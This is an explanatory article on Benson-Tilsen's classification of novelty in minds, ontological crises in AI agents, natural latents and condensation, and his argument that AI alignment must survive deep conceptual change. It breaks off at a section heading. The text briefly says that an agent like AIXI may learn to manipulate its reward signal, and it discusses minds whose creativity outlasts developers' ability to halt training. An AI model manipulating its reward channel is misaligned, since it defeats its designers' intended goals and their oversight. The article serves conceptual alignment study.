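# Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's four kinds of novelty, and the case that AI alignment must survive deep conceptual change

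## The four kinds of novelty

The mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen describes four ways new understanding can relate to the mind that gains it. Endosystemic novelty fits within the mind's existing system of concepts and skills, diasystemic novelty runs throughout that system, parasystemic novelty grows up alongside it, and ectosystemic novelty remains outside it. He introduced the terms in *Endo-, Dia-, Para-, and Ecto-systemic novelty*, a short essay he completed on 10 January 2023 and posted on his blog and the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment. Alignment means making an AI system that has the effects on the world its human operators or designers intend.

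In June 2017, Benson-Tilsen joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, where he worked on alignment. MIRI's staff page lists logical uncertainty and reflectively stable decision making among his subjects. He has since turned to human intelligence enhancement, according to his profile on the funding platform Manifund.

He describes the 2023 essay as closer to research notes than to exposition, and he warns that his terms may shift from one essay to the next. The warning is fair, since the definitions fill only four short paragraphs and most of the rest is analogies and examples, at least one of which he partly takes back later. He makes no argument about alignment in the essay. He argues in other texts, which take some of their vocabulary from the classification, that alignment would have to survive deep conceptual change.

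### Minds, elements and systems

Benson-Tilsen uses "mind" broadly, for both people and AI systems, without defining it precisely. *Structure, creativity, and novelty* (Benson-Tilsen, 2022) defines an element as anything that combines with other things to make up a mind, at any level of description. His nearly ninety examples include concepts, skills, memories, habits of inference, algorithms and emotions. They also include values and goals, so the term covers what a mind wants as well as what it knows. He concedes that "element" is hardly a type at all, and that a statement that makes sense for one element may make none for another.

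A system is a set of elements together with the relations between them. Benson-Tilsen glosses the word as "together-standing". *Are there cognitive realms?* (Benson-Tilsen, 2022) gives an example from programming of how an element's effect depends on the rest of the system. If programmers follow a rule that no function (a named, reusable piece of code) may alter the data it receives, everyone writes code that relies on the rule. A function that does alter its data will then confuse people and break things, although the same function might be harmless in a program without the rule.

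An ontology here is the set of concepts a mind uses to describe the world. A beginner at chess describes a position as pieces on squares, while a strong player also uses concepts such as open files and weak pawns.

Novelty is understanding a mind gains that it did not already have in fully explicit form. It is relative to a mind, so an idea that is new to a pupil may be familiar to the teacher. In his 2022 essay on structure, Benson-Tilsen uses "creativity" only for a mind's internal production of new elements, which includes searching and trying things out. A mind can also acquire elements it did not create, for example by copying an idea from another mind. It can also encounter novelty without acquiring it. If someone knows nothing about gears or how hot gas pushes a piston, the structure that makes a car move will still be new to them no matter how many cars they watch speed past.

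### Within the system, and throughout it

Endosystemic novelty (Greek *endo*, "within") connects to a mind's existing elements in ways analogous to how those elements already connect to each other. Benson-Tilsen also calls it "basis-aligned" or "in-ontology". In the analogy of a mind to a language, a new word is endosystemic. A new English noun, for example, takes an article and a plural and can be the subject of a verb, just as existing nouns do. In the analogy to a computer program, a new function definition is endosystemic because other code calls it the same way it calls existing functions. He thinks most of what people ordinarily call a new idea is mainly of this kind.

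Diasystemic novelty (*dia*, "through") consists of many shifts in many existing elements or relations, which together form something coherent or characteristically patterned. Its synonyms are "cross-cutting", "basis-skew" and "ontological shift". Each shift may be slight. The shifts may also fall on a few elements that shape much of what the mind does, so the mind's overall character changes even though most of its parts look the same.

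Benson-Tilsen's linguistic example is a grammatical innovation. He first suggests a sound shift but prefers grammar, later explaining that a change in pronunciation is barely understanding at all. A new way of marking tense, by contrast, affects nearly every sentence spoken afterwards. His programming example is refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing its results. Someone might rewrite a program from an object-oriented style, which bundles data together with the operations on it, into a functional style, which builds everything from functions that turn inputs into outputs, or the reverse. He adds that the rewriting must reveal underlying structure, since otherwise it could change just as much of the program without teaching anyone anything. His historical example is algebra, where mathematicians once wrote out in words what they now write as x² − x + 1 = 0. He notes that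 a change of style need not bring any new structure, but he counts this one as genuine diasystemic novelty.

One way to tell whether novelty is endosystemic or diasystemic is to imagine removing it. Removing a recent noun from English would leave the rest of the language unchanged, but removing a tense would mean revising sentences throughout the language, because a tense isn't confined to one part of it. The distinction doesn't depend on how much a mind learns, since a thousand new nouns can all be endosystemic and a single grammatical change can be diasystemic.

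Benson-Tilsen treats a move between "cognitive realms" as the most extreme form of diasystemic novelty. A cognitive realm is a whole mode of thinking that has no limit on what could be understood within it and differs fundamentally from other realms. He does not know whether such realms exist, and his essay on them lists reasons for and against.

### Alongside the system, and outside it

The other two kinds are easier to confuse, because both have only loose ties to the mind as a whole.

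Parasystemic novelty (*para*, "beside") is tightly integrated within a subsystem of the mind but only loosely into the rest. It is not basis-aligned, since it lies outside the tightly knit systems the mind already had. It is also not cross-cutting, since most of the mind neither changes nor takes part. Ectosystemic novelty (*ecto*, "outside") is merely juxtaposed with or appended to the mind, joined to it by a narrow interface or by an external mechanism that pools results. Benson-Tilsen separates the two partly by degree of integration, but mainly by whether the novelty starts or extends a tightly integrated subsystem, which only parasystemic novelty does.

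Specialised jargon is his linguistic example of parasystemic novelty, along with the formation of dialects. The terms of organic chemistry depend heavily on one another, so a speaker who learns a few soon needs more. They take their grammar from ordinary English and otherwise do not affect it. An encounter with a foreign language is ectosystemic. A traveller with a phrasebook can match a few dozen expressions to their translations and use them to get a meal or a train ticket, but the phrases do not begin to form a language in the traveller's head.

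This example can mislead because a foreign language is itself tightly integrated. Only integration inside the mind in question counts. The traveller has only the phrasebook, and the grammar that holds the language together is in other people's minds. Someone who becomes fluent has built that grammar as a subsystem of their own, so by the definitions the novelty is then at least parasystemic.

Programming shows the contrast between parasystemic and ectosystemic novelty more clearly. A library is ready-made code that a programmer brings into a program, for example to draw charts. Its parts depend closely on each other and touch the rest of the program at the few points where it needs a chart. Benson-Tilsen classes using a library as parasystemic and adds "especially, modifying", which fits the definition because a programmer who modifies the library is extending the subsystem. An API, or application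 programming interface, is a fixed set of requests that one program can send to another. A program that fetches the weather from a remote service through an API receives a temperature but none of the code behind it, and it would run as before with any other service that returned the same figures. Using an API this way is ectosystemic, and so is running the code through a profiler, a separate tool that measures how long each part takes.

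Looseness also depends on the standpoint. In the comments under the essay, Benson-Tilsen (2023) said he had in mind two systems, each fairly integrated within itself but only loosely integrated with the other, so each is parasystemic novelty from the other's point of view. The term sounds one-sided only because he was thinking of a large mind that has been growing for a long time and acquires a little new material.

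The exchange began with pidgins, the improvised speech of people who have no language in common. A commenter proposed that a pidgin is itself parasystemic novelty. Benson-Tilsen thought it too unstable, a "froth of little connections" that form and break between speakers, but he granted that this activity ties the established languages together closely enough to make them parasystemic to each other. This departs from the essay, which offers pidgins as evidence that the languages do not integrate. He said that he knew very little about pidgins and was relying on the linguist Derek Bickerton's descriptions, which are controversial, so not much should rest on this example. He calls creoles, the full languages that can develop out of pidgins, "systemopoetic". A creole starts a system, as parasystemic novelty does, but has no wider system to belong to.

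He also applies the distinction to whole designs for reasoning, which perhaps illustrate it most clearly. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that considers every possible computer program as a predictor and gives more weight to those that have predicted well. A new predictor interacts with the others only through the comparison that sets its weight, so Benson-Tilsen calls the method "made of ectosystemic novelty". Market-like methods are similar but somewhat more integrated. His example is Garrabrant induction, in which traders bet on the truth of mathematical statements. It comes from "Logical Induction", a paper he collaborated on before he joined MIRI. Comprehensive AI Services, a proposal by the engineer Eric Drexler, would obtain general intelligence from many separate systems that each perform their own tasks. The result would be a mind made wholly of parasystemic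 novelty. Each service has its own internal organisation, and services cooperate when a task needs several of them, but no central agent makes the decisions or shares what one service understands with all the rest.

The same scheme applies, more loosely, to the history of a species. A new genetic variant is endosystemic, and the change from asexual to sexual reproduction is diasystemic. The splitting off of a new species is parasystemic, and an encounter with a virus, which carries foreign DNA, is ectosystemic.

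### The vector analogy

Benson-Tilsen compares endosystemic and diasystemic novelty, but not the other two kinds, to movements in geometry, which explains the synonyms "basis-aligned" and "basis-skew". A basis is a set of reference directions that can be combined to reach any position in a space, as east and north can on a map. Endosystemic novelty is like a movement along one basis vector. Diasystemic novelty is like a movement along a vector that has a positive dot product with many basis vectors. Multiplying two vectors' matching coordinates and adding the results gives their dot product. When one of the two is a basis vector of length 1, the dot product is the distance the other vector covers in that direction.

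Benson-Tilsen gives no numbers, so those in the following example are only illustrative. The example uses a four-dimensional space, with one dimension for each of four existing elements of a mind.

- The step (1, 0, 0, 0) has length 1. Its dot product with the first basis vector is 1, and with each of the other three it is 0.
- The step (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) also has length 1, since 4 × 0.5² = 1. Its dot product with every one of the four basis vectors is 0.5.

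The mind moves equally far in both cases, but the difference between them grows with the number of dimensions. A step of length 1 spread evenly over 100 dimensions covers 0.1 in each, and over 10,000 dimensions it covers only 0.01. An observer who inspected the elements one at a time would see almost no change.

Which of the two steps is skew depends on the basis. The vectors (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5) all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so they serve equally well as a basis. In this basis, the evenly spread step lies along a single basis vector, and (1, 0, 0, 0) has a dot product of 0.5 with all four. Similarly, whether an idea is diasystemic novelty depends on the mind acquiring it. Benson-Tilsen writes that functional programming is diasystemic novelty "for some people", and presumably it is not for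 a programmer who learned that style first.

The analogy fails in at least two ways. First, diasystemic novelty by definition requires the many shifts to add up to something coherent. The dot product doesn't measure coherence, since even a direction picked at random has a positive dot product with about half of the basis vectors. Second, and more seriously, both steps stay inside the old space, so each only recombines what the mind already had, while new structure may need a new dimension. A step along a fifth dimension, (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), has a dot product of 0 with all four of the old basis vectors. Even the new word fits the analogy poorly, since a word that the language lacked seems more like an added coordinate than a move along an existing one.

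In the philosophy of science, Gärdenfors and Zenker (2013), in *Theory change as dimensional change*, treat the concepts behind a scientific theory as a space and sort theory change into five types. A theory can gain or lose special laws, and its dimensions can change in scale, in importance, or in how separable they are from one another. In the fifth type, the theory gains or loses dimensions. Gärdenfors and Zenker think only the replacement of dimensions comes close to a revolution. Benson-Tilsen's geometric analogy does not allow for the fifth type, although his verbal definition of diasystemic novelty does not exclude it.

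He describes the four terms as "more like overlapping regions" in the space of ways that novelty can relate to a mind, and some of his examples fall into several regions at once. For example, when one language comes to dominate another, the weaker one may borrow a few words over generations, which is endosystemic novelty. The weaker language may instead change throughout, or the dominant one may replace it, which is a destructive form of ectosystemic novelty. Which description fits depends on how violent the contact is, how integrated the two languages become, and which language is treated as the mind.

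## Hard cases and the link to ontological crises

An agent faces an ontological crisis when its goals are stated in concepts that its new picture of the world does not contain. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the goal is ultimately about atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum ontology, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the ontology may not refer to them at all. The agent cannot plan until it finds a way to rank the states it now believes in.

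One way to avoid the problem is to define the goal in terms of the agent's raw inputs, which stay the same whatever the agent believes about their causes. AIXI, an idealised agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, works this way. It predicts by Solomonoff induction and always tries to maximise the values that arrive in its reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about what happens in the environment, and the reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate.

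### Carrying a goal from one ontology to another

De Blanc instead translates the goal. He assumes that the old ontology, O₀, and the new one, O₁, are both finite state models, which have a finite number of hidden states. Each time the agent acts, the action and the previous state determine the probabilities of the new state, and the new state determines the probabilities of what the agent observes. A utility function U gives each state of O₀ a number for how desirable it is. The translation takes three steps.

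1. Construct a map φ from new states to old ones. A new state may have no single counterpart, so φ gives each new state a probability distribution over the old states. Construct a second map in the other direction, which de Blanc writes as φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse.
2. Adjust both maps until each model simulates the other as closely as possible. To predict the result of an action in O₁, for example, translate the starting state into O₀, apply the action there, and translate the result back. It should match what O₁ predicts directly. The two models should also agree about observations. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and minimises the total.
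3. Give each new state the average utility of the old states it maps to, weighted by their probabilities. The new utility function is U∘φ, which means applying φ first and then U.

He tries this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. The agent can move left or right, can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. De Blanc's program starts from random maps and improves them in small steps. Different runs can get stuck at different solutions, so he takes the best of ten. In the best solution, φ maps each end of the new corridor to the matching end of the old one, the second location to the second, and the fourth to the third. It splits the middle location almost evenly between the old second and third locations, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The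 new utility is therefore 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, as one would expect.

The right end is an easy goal to carry over because the agent can see when it is there. If the agent had wanted to stand at the old third location, the same map would give the new fourth location a utility of 1 and the middle one a utility of 0.496. The original goal doesn't determine whether the middle location should get about half the utility. De Blanc observes that translating into the other ontology and back nearly recovers the starting point, but this is less accurate for the middle location, which returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276 and is more likely to come back as either of its neighbours.

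De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and computationally intractable for large ontologies. The method also requires the agent's sensors and possible actions to stay the same. In Benson-Tilsen's terms, the corridor is an example of endosystemic novelty, since the fifth location connects to its neighbours just as the other four do. De Blanc does not apply the method to the physics example, which looks much more like a diasystemic change.

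### Several kinds of physics side by side

In *Endo-, Dia-, Para-, and Ecto-systemic novelty*, Benson-Tilsen notes that people sometimes illustrate ontological crises with the shift from Newtonian mechanics to relativity and quantum mechanics, which makes quantum mechanics look diasystemic. He thinks "parasystemic" may be a better description for most people. They have an intuitive physics of everyday objects, and those who study physics add Newtonian, relativistic and quantum mechanics. The ideas within each of these are much more tightly connected to one another than to ideas in the others, and each remains in use. An engineer might catch a ball by intuition, design a bridge with Newtonian mechanics and design a transistor with quantum mechanics.

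He does not spell out what this means for ontological crises, but on his reading no old concept is lost. Someone who learns quantum mechanics can still think of atoms as small moving objects, and a goal about the temperature of a room still makes sense in those terms. De Blanc's agent faces a crisis because it replaces one ontology with another. If people seldom do that when they learn physics, the standard example may not show such a crisis.

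Keeping both ontologies may only postpone the problem, though. Suppose the temperature-keeping agent retains its classical model and considers cooling a gas so far that the atoms stop behaving as separate objects. The classical model would predict the outcome wrongly. The quantum model would predict it correctly but does not contain the goal, so the agent still needs something like de Blanc's φ.

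Research on learning supports the idea that old concepts survive. *How Children's Cognitive Reflection Shapes Their Science Understanding* describes evidence against the traditional view in psychology that a scientific theory replaces the intuitive one. When undergraduates have to classify things quickly as alive or not alive, they tend to make the same mistakes as preschoolers, such as calling moving but non-living things alive. Patients with Alzheimer's disease make these mistakes even when they have plenty of time.

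Physics provides similar evidence. According to *A Systematic Review of MRI Neuroimaging for Education Research*, Masson and colleagues scanned the brains of expert and novice students as they judged whether electric circuits were correct. When a circuit reflected a common misconception, the experts showed more activity in regions associated with inhibition. The researchers concluded that the experts still had the misconception and needed to suppress it. This is weaker evidence than the errors under time pressure, because those brain regions are also active in many other tasks.

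The same findings make the systems look less separate than Benson-Tilsen suggests. If an expert has to suppress an old idea to use a new one, the two are more than loosely connected. Beginners mix them even more. *Cognitive Issues in Learning Advanced Physics* (2016) reports that students often over-generalise classical intuitions to the quantum world and draw wrong conclusions. Education researchers also disagree about what has to change in such a student. *Ontological Flexibility and the Learning of Quantum Mechanics* (2014) lists concepts, beliefs, ontologies and ways of framing a problem as candidates. "Parasystemic" may therefore describe a trained physicist's eventual understanding better than it describes the process of learning.

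### Where novelty and crisis come apart

Diasystemic novelty need not cause an ontological crisis. After algebra moved to symbolic notation, a mathematician who wanted to solve an old problem still knew what would count as solving it. A small endosystemic change, however, can cause a crisis. In the corridor example, adding one location leaves the goal of standing at the third location without a clear meaning. How new understanding fits into a mind is therefore a separate question from whether the mind's goals still make sense afterwards.

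The reasoning designs that Benson-Tilsen classifies are harder to compare with de Blanc's agent because they have no single ontology in which to state a goal. In Solomonoff induction, each predictor can represent the world in its own way, and the predictors share only the inputs they try to predict, so it is natural for AIXI's goal to concern its inputs. Solomonoff induction is also somewhat hard to classify. If a new predictor gains most of the weight, all the forecasts may change even though no existing predictor has changed. Judged by its effects, this looks diasystemic. Benson-Tilsen calls it ectosystemic, a label that depends on integration, which someone who saw only the forecasts could not judge.

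Traders in a market of predictors need no concepts in common, even though they can respond to prices that other traders' bets have moved. In Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services, an ontological crisis could stay within a single service. A navigation service could replace its whole model of the road network without affecting a delivery service that still received routes in the same format. A goal for the whole collection of services, such as keeping a city supplied with food, would be harder to place, because there might be no service with the concepts to express it. The goal would then have to be built into the requests that services send each other.

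According to Benson-Tilsen, merely scaling up a faculty is not novelty, though it often leads to some. A bigger neural network contains no new understanding before training, but it may acquire more during training. He thinks the same is plausibly true of a larger memory. The extra capacity adds no understanding by itself, but it could later have diasystemic effects by changing the way many of the mind's elements interact.

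He also separates the diasystemic from the inexplicit, meaning what a mind has not put into words or any similar form. The two often go together, perhaps because a change that runs throughout a mind is large and hard to see from inside. But a change can be both diasystemic and explicit, as when someone reads about Bayesian epistemology, which treats beliefs as probabilities to be revised in light of evidence, and then deliberately applies it everywhere. The movements a person uses to unlock their front door are endosystemic, because one part can change without the others, as when the person starts keeping the keys in a different pocket. They are also usually inexplicit, since few people could describe them without some thought.

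This distinction matters for AI. Benson-Tilsen raises the possibility that humanity may already have written down enough knowledge to make an agent extremely powerful if it could gather, integrate and apply it all. The novelty such an agent would still lack might be diasystemic, since the individual facts are already available. But he guesses, without giving evidence, that AI systems are more likely to gain diasystemic novelty by creating endosystemic novelty themselves than by reading about it.

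### Thinking in two languages at once

The comments on pidgins led Benson-Tilsen to say that two loosely connected systems are each parasystemic from the other's standpoint. They also concern how such systems become connected. The commenter argued that children who grow up with a pidgin add structure to it until it becomes a creole, independent of its parent languages. Benson-Tilsen tentatively suggested that the stable part of the arrangement is the speakers' ability to invent expressions on the spot.

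In the physics example too, which system is new depends on what the mind already knows. Quantum mechanics is the new and loosely attached system for a student who knows only Newtonian mechanics, but for an imaginary mind that grew up with quantum mechanics, it would be the everyday physics of balls and tables. The student could understand a goal stated in terms of everyday objects directly, while the other mind would need it translated, even if both eventually learn the same physics.

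Benson-Tilsen ends the essay by asking whether diasystemic novelty requires global changes, or whether one can "think in two languages at the same time". He tentatively relates this question to the psychologist Jean Piaget's distinction between assimilation and accommodation. A child assimilates a new experience by fitting it into an existing schema, or pattern of thought, and accommodates it by changing the schema. For example, a child might first assimilate a zebra by calling it a horse, then accommodate it by forming separate ideas of horses and zebras.

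The match is only partial. Endosystemic novelty adds a new element to the mind, which assimilation need not do. Accommodation can affect a single schema, whereas diasystemic novelty involves many coordinated shifts. Accommodation also need not destroy what came before. *Ausubel's meaningful learning re-visited*, a review of theories of learning, notes that Piaget allowed new schemas to coexist with earlier conceptions. This and the experiments on time pressure suggest that people can at least keep two systems. It is less clear whether they use both at once, since the experts in the circuit study seemed to be suppressing one.

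### Concepts that survive translation

If a mind replaces its ontology, a goal can survive when the new ontology contains enough information to recover the old concept. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove conditions that guarantee this. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each explain their observations with latent variables, which may be completely different for each agent. A latent variable is a quantity an agent does not observe directly, such as the bias of a coin. Alice can also stand for an old scientific theory and Bob for its successor. The theorem involves three conditions.

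- **Agreement on observables:** Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to two observed parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. They may disagree about other things.
- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Alice's latent variable, and also given Bob's. Each latent variable thus accounts for everything that connects X₁ with X₂.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to determine the value of Alice's latent variable, and so is X₂ alone.

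Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable natural if it satisfies both mediation and redundancy. If Alice's latent variable is natural, it is a function of Bob's, so anyone who knows the value of Bob's can work out the value of Alice's. This is because X₁ and X₂ each carry the value of Alice's variable, and Bob's must account for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common.

No weaker condition gives the same guarantee. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable, because either one trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent variable is therefore guaranteed to be a function of Bob's only if it is a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

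The result holds approximately when its conditions hold only approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and records the majority result, heads or tails, for each batch. The two majorities will usually match unless the coin is nearly fair. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that seeing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the first, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

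Temperature is another of their examples, and it makes de Blanc's physics problem look easier. In a gas at equilibrium, any medium-sized chunk gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and distant chunks are approximately independent given that temperature. Suppose the classical and quantum models make the same predictions about many thermometer readings in two distant places. If the quantum model also accounts for everything that connects the two sets of readings, the temperature can be recovered from it, even if it contains no classical atoms. This argument doesn't cover a goal about the exact position of one atom, because the rest of the gas carries almost no information about that position.

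Natural latent variables do not always exist, and the theorem does not provide a method for finding the function that connects the agents' concepts. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latent variables.

The guarantee partly covers diasystemic change, because it does not depend on how Bob's ontology came about or how he organises it. A natural concept can therefore survive even if everything around it has shifted. But the guarantee applies to concepts that one can pick out individually, and diasystemic novelty is a pattern across many elements. Small errors can also add up. If a mind could recover each of 10,000 old concepts to within 0.01 bits, it might still have lost up to 100 bits about all of them together. Many of the elements Benson-Tilsen has in mind are also skills and habits of inference, not variables that describe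 the world.

### Comparing whole systems of concepts

*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) emphasises that concepts can also split, merge and change names as explanations improve. Following them one at a time therefore misses part of what happens. Sam Eisenstat, whom Benson-Tilsen thanks in the 2023 essay for related conversations, has developed a theory called condensation that compares whole sets of concepts. In *Condensation* (2025), Abram Demski explains the theory with an information desk whose clerks answer questions from a set of notebooks. Each notebook is labelled with the questions it helps answer, and the clerks must fetch every notebook with a relevant label. The best arrangement minimises the total amount of text they fetch.

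Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary Condensation*, gives a small example. A coin flip selects either animals or tools as a topic, and each of three words is then one of two possibilities within that topic. Storing each word separately takes two bits, so a question about two words requires four. The topic is a useful concept because storing it once, rather than with every word, reduces this to three bits, one for the topic and one for each of the two words.

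Eisenstat proved that if two sets of concepts are both close to the best possible arrangement, they must approximately correspond. Gillen and Chiang (2026) show in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* that the agreement between natural latent variables is a special case of this result. Condensation applies to many concepts at different levels of generality, but its guarantee is weaker. Even in the ideal case, recovering a concept may require both its counterpart and the more general concepts above it.

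This brings condensation closer to diasystemic change. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) explains that concepts match one to one only under strict conditions, including that they are well separated. Without that separation, a small group of concepts in one system determines each concept in the other. His example is a random walk, a path made of random steps. Two people can summarise the same walk by recording its position at different times. Their records will not match item by item, but a few of one person's entries will roughly determine each of the other's. Translation can therefore remain possible even when many boundaries between concepts move at once. Benson-Tilsen's vector analogy does not allow for new concepts that no combination of the old ones can define, but condensation does, as Demski points out.

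Condensation, like the theory of natural latents, assumes that the two agents already share some variables, and a near-perfect arrangement is not always possible. Kirchner tested Eisenstat's way of scoring arrangements on small language models but did not test whether two good arrangements agree. Demski writes in *Condensation & Relevance* (2026) that he does not think condensation yet clarifies "grammar-like phenomena", and grammatical innovation is Benson-Tilsen's linguistic example of diasystemic novelty.

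## Why alignment would have to survive deep change

Benson-Tilsen argues that an advanced AI system will stay safe only if whatever makes it safe survives changes to parts of the system that its designers assumed were fixed. He made this argument over about eighteen months, in a short forum post and three companion essays to his classification of novelty. The argument has four premises.

- People want advanced AI because they want understanding that they lack, so the AI must gain a lot of novelty. He wrote this in an essay completed on 17 January 2023, a week after the classification.
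- A strong mind goes on creating novelty for as long as it runs. This is the thesis of *A strong mind continues its trajectory of creativity* (Benson-Tilsen, 2023), completed on 29 January.
- As the novelty accumulates, an observer's understanding of the mind goes out of date. He argues this in *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty* (Benson-Tilsen, 2023), completed on 11 March.
- Under that much change, a feature of the mind persists only if something makes it persist. This comes from *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood* (Benson-Tilsen, 2024), a statement in six steps that he posted in June 2024.

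### Understanding that people lack

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be able to learn and reason about as wide a range of things as people can. Benson-Tilsen thinks people want it so that they can understand things nobody yet understands. For example, he says they might hope for designs for tiny machines that they could read and build from. For the AI, such designs would be endosystemic novelty. It would probably also need a way of organising its thought that produces such designs quickly, which would be diasystemic novelty. For humans, all of this is ectosystemic unless they follow the AI's learning as it happens. They can still benefit, as someone who knows nothing about pipes benefits from hiring a plumber.

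He doesn't think all such understanding is dangerous. He calls a piece of structure "hand-holdable" if people can easily keep a mind's discovery and use of it safe. Nobody understands exactly why AlphaZero makes a given chess move, but that doesn't matter because the program only plays a narrow kind of game. Science is his example of something that isn't hand-holdable, because scientists keep reshaping their thinking to describe new phenomena and nobody can mark out in advance where that will lead. He admits that the idea is unrefined. Someone might be able to combine many harmless facts to work out how to build a nuclear weapon from junk in a garage, so perhaps only a whole mind can be hand-holdable.

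Someone could accept that people want new understanding but doubt that the AI must change much to get it. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written dialogue with Benson-Tilsen, Abram Demski discusses the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning every conclusion that follows from some combination of what people already know. He thinks an AI that came near it would answer experts' questions better than the experts do. Demski was discussing how soon AGI might arrive, but the idea also supports this doubt, since an AI could derive many new conclusions without changing how it thinks. Benson-Tilsen could answer that there are far too many combinations to try, and that finding the useful ones quickly may require the kind of new thinking he describes.

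### Creativity that runs with the mind

Benson-Tilsen uses the Latin phrase *ex quo*, "out of which", for the elements from which new structure in a mind comes. A source can be distal, acting through intermediate steps, or proximal, acting directly. Evolution is a distal source of scientific understanding, and the proximal source is people thinking and investigating, so science would continue if human evolution stopped tomorrow. In a neural network, the distal source is training, a search procedure that makes a long series of small adjustments. The features the network has already learned are a more proximal source, because they determine which adjustment will help next. In the AI systems of early 2023, nearly all creativity depended on training, so developers could end most of it by stopping training.

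He suspects that a very strong mind would be different. A mind that becomes much more capable than every mind around it can't have done so mainly by copying them, so something in it must generate new understanding. Nobody understands creativity well enough to program this directly, so a developer who succeeds in making a strong mind will have made one that found its own way to be creative. Its methods of learning will be among the things it has learned, and they would keep running after the developer turned off the training procedure.

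He also argues that ordinary thinking and creative thinking are largely the same activity. A chess player who knows to bring pieces into play early may have to decide whether a move that blocks a bishop is still best because it stops the opponent's plan. Working this out both applies the old idea and extends it. Similarly, scribes who had a symbol for one word reused it for the sound of another, solving one small problem at a time, and eventually they had new scripts. Benson-Tilsen sees no clear line between using existing symbols and inventing new ones.

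He offers these only as a rough argument, and he mentions some evidence against it. Sedatives, for example, suppress some of a person's creativity while leaving other functions working. He also considers a mind that adapts its ideas to each new situation and then forgets having done so, so the results wouldn't accumulate. He calls this "a delicate, probably unnatural carving".

A commenter replied that neural networks seem to do just this, since they do a lot of reasoning and throw it away, so perhaps it is neither delicate nor unnatural. Benson-Tilsen answered that humans do something crucial to their intelligence when they perform certain language tasks, and that a language model performs the same tasks without doing it. This defends his view of human intelligence, but if a system can do such a task well without the crucial activity, then at least that task doesn't require creativity.

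### The mathematics of 2026

In the January essay, Benson-Tilsen wrote that once developers stop adjusting a current AI system, it behaves as a fixed function "that doesn't provide earth-shaking capabilities". Later results in mathematics test this claim. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that Liam Price, an amateur mathematician, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of a problem posed by Paul Erdős, and the model solved it. In August, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems on which mathematicians had made no progress for at least a decade (Willison, 2026). Each solution cost less than $2,000 to produce, though OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had tried. The same month, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that a staff member had asked an unreleased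 version of its model Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a function closely connected to prime numbers. Claude did not prove it on that attempt, but it showed that at least 67.2% of the zeros satisfy the hypothesis, up from the previous bound of 41.6%.

In December an internal Claude model settled the invariant subspace problem. A Hilbert space is a space in which lengths and angles make sense. A bounded linear operator moves the space's points in a way that respects addition and scaling and never stretches a length by more than some fixed factor. Mathematicians had spent decades asking whether every such operator on an infinite-dimensional, complex, separable Hilbert space must map some smaller closed subspace into itself, other than the one containing only zero, and Claude constructed an operator that does not.

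Benson-Tilsen's remark fairly described the systems of January 2023. It no longer holds as a rule for systems that have finished training, unless "earth-shaking" means much more than solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. GPT-5.4 Pro is the clearest counterexample, because it was a released product and Price could not have changed its parameters by typing in a question.

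The evidence for his premise is mixed. These models produced new structure simply by running, which supports his view that creativity is part of a mind's ordinary operation. But the premise also requires the novelty to build up inside the mind, and producing a proof doesn't change a model whose parameters are fixed. At present the results accumulate mainly outside the model, in published papers. Developers may train a later model on those papers, but they can examine one model before they build the next. If a system learned continuously, they would have no pause between versions in which to examine it.

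Benson-Tilsen might deny that the results show the kind of creativity he means. In the dialogue with Demski, he calls an idea "originary" for a mind if the mind is the source of its own grasp of the idea, even if others had it first. Children mostly work out for themselves what a chair is and then attach the word to the concept. He thought language models did not learn this way and did poorly on truly novel tasks. Demski agreed that they did poorly, citing proofs of new theorems that looked plausible but assumed what they were supposed to prove, though the mathematical results of 2026 have made that example outdated.

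When a commenter later asked Benson-Tilsen whether AI solutions to open problems, including two of Erdős's, had changed his mind, he replied, "Very little / hard to evaluate". He considers inventing a concept that mathematicians find interesting a narrower achievement than proving something new. If mathematicians began to take many concepts from the models' reasoning and build theories on them, it would surprise and alarm him, though he might still not consider it a large step towards general intelligence. The commenter's examples were much smaller than the results of August and December. The proof that Price obtained comes closer to Benson-Tilsen's standard, because Jared Lichtman, Terence Tao and other mathematicians developed its method and used it to prove further conjectures. However, the method relies on a function that number theorists have used since the nineteenth century, so only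 the model's use of it was new.

These results pose some difficulty for the larger argument whether or not they involve the creativity he means. If they do, a mind can exercise that creativity without being changed by it. If they don't, people can get much of the understanding they want from systems that lack it, which weakens the case for expecting deep change.

### How an observer's understanding goes out of date

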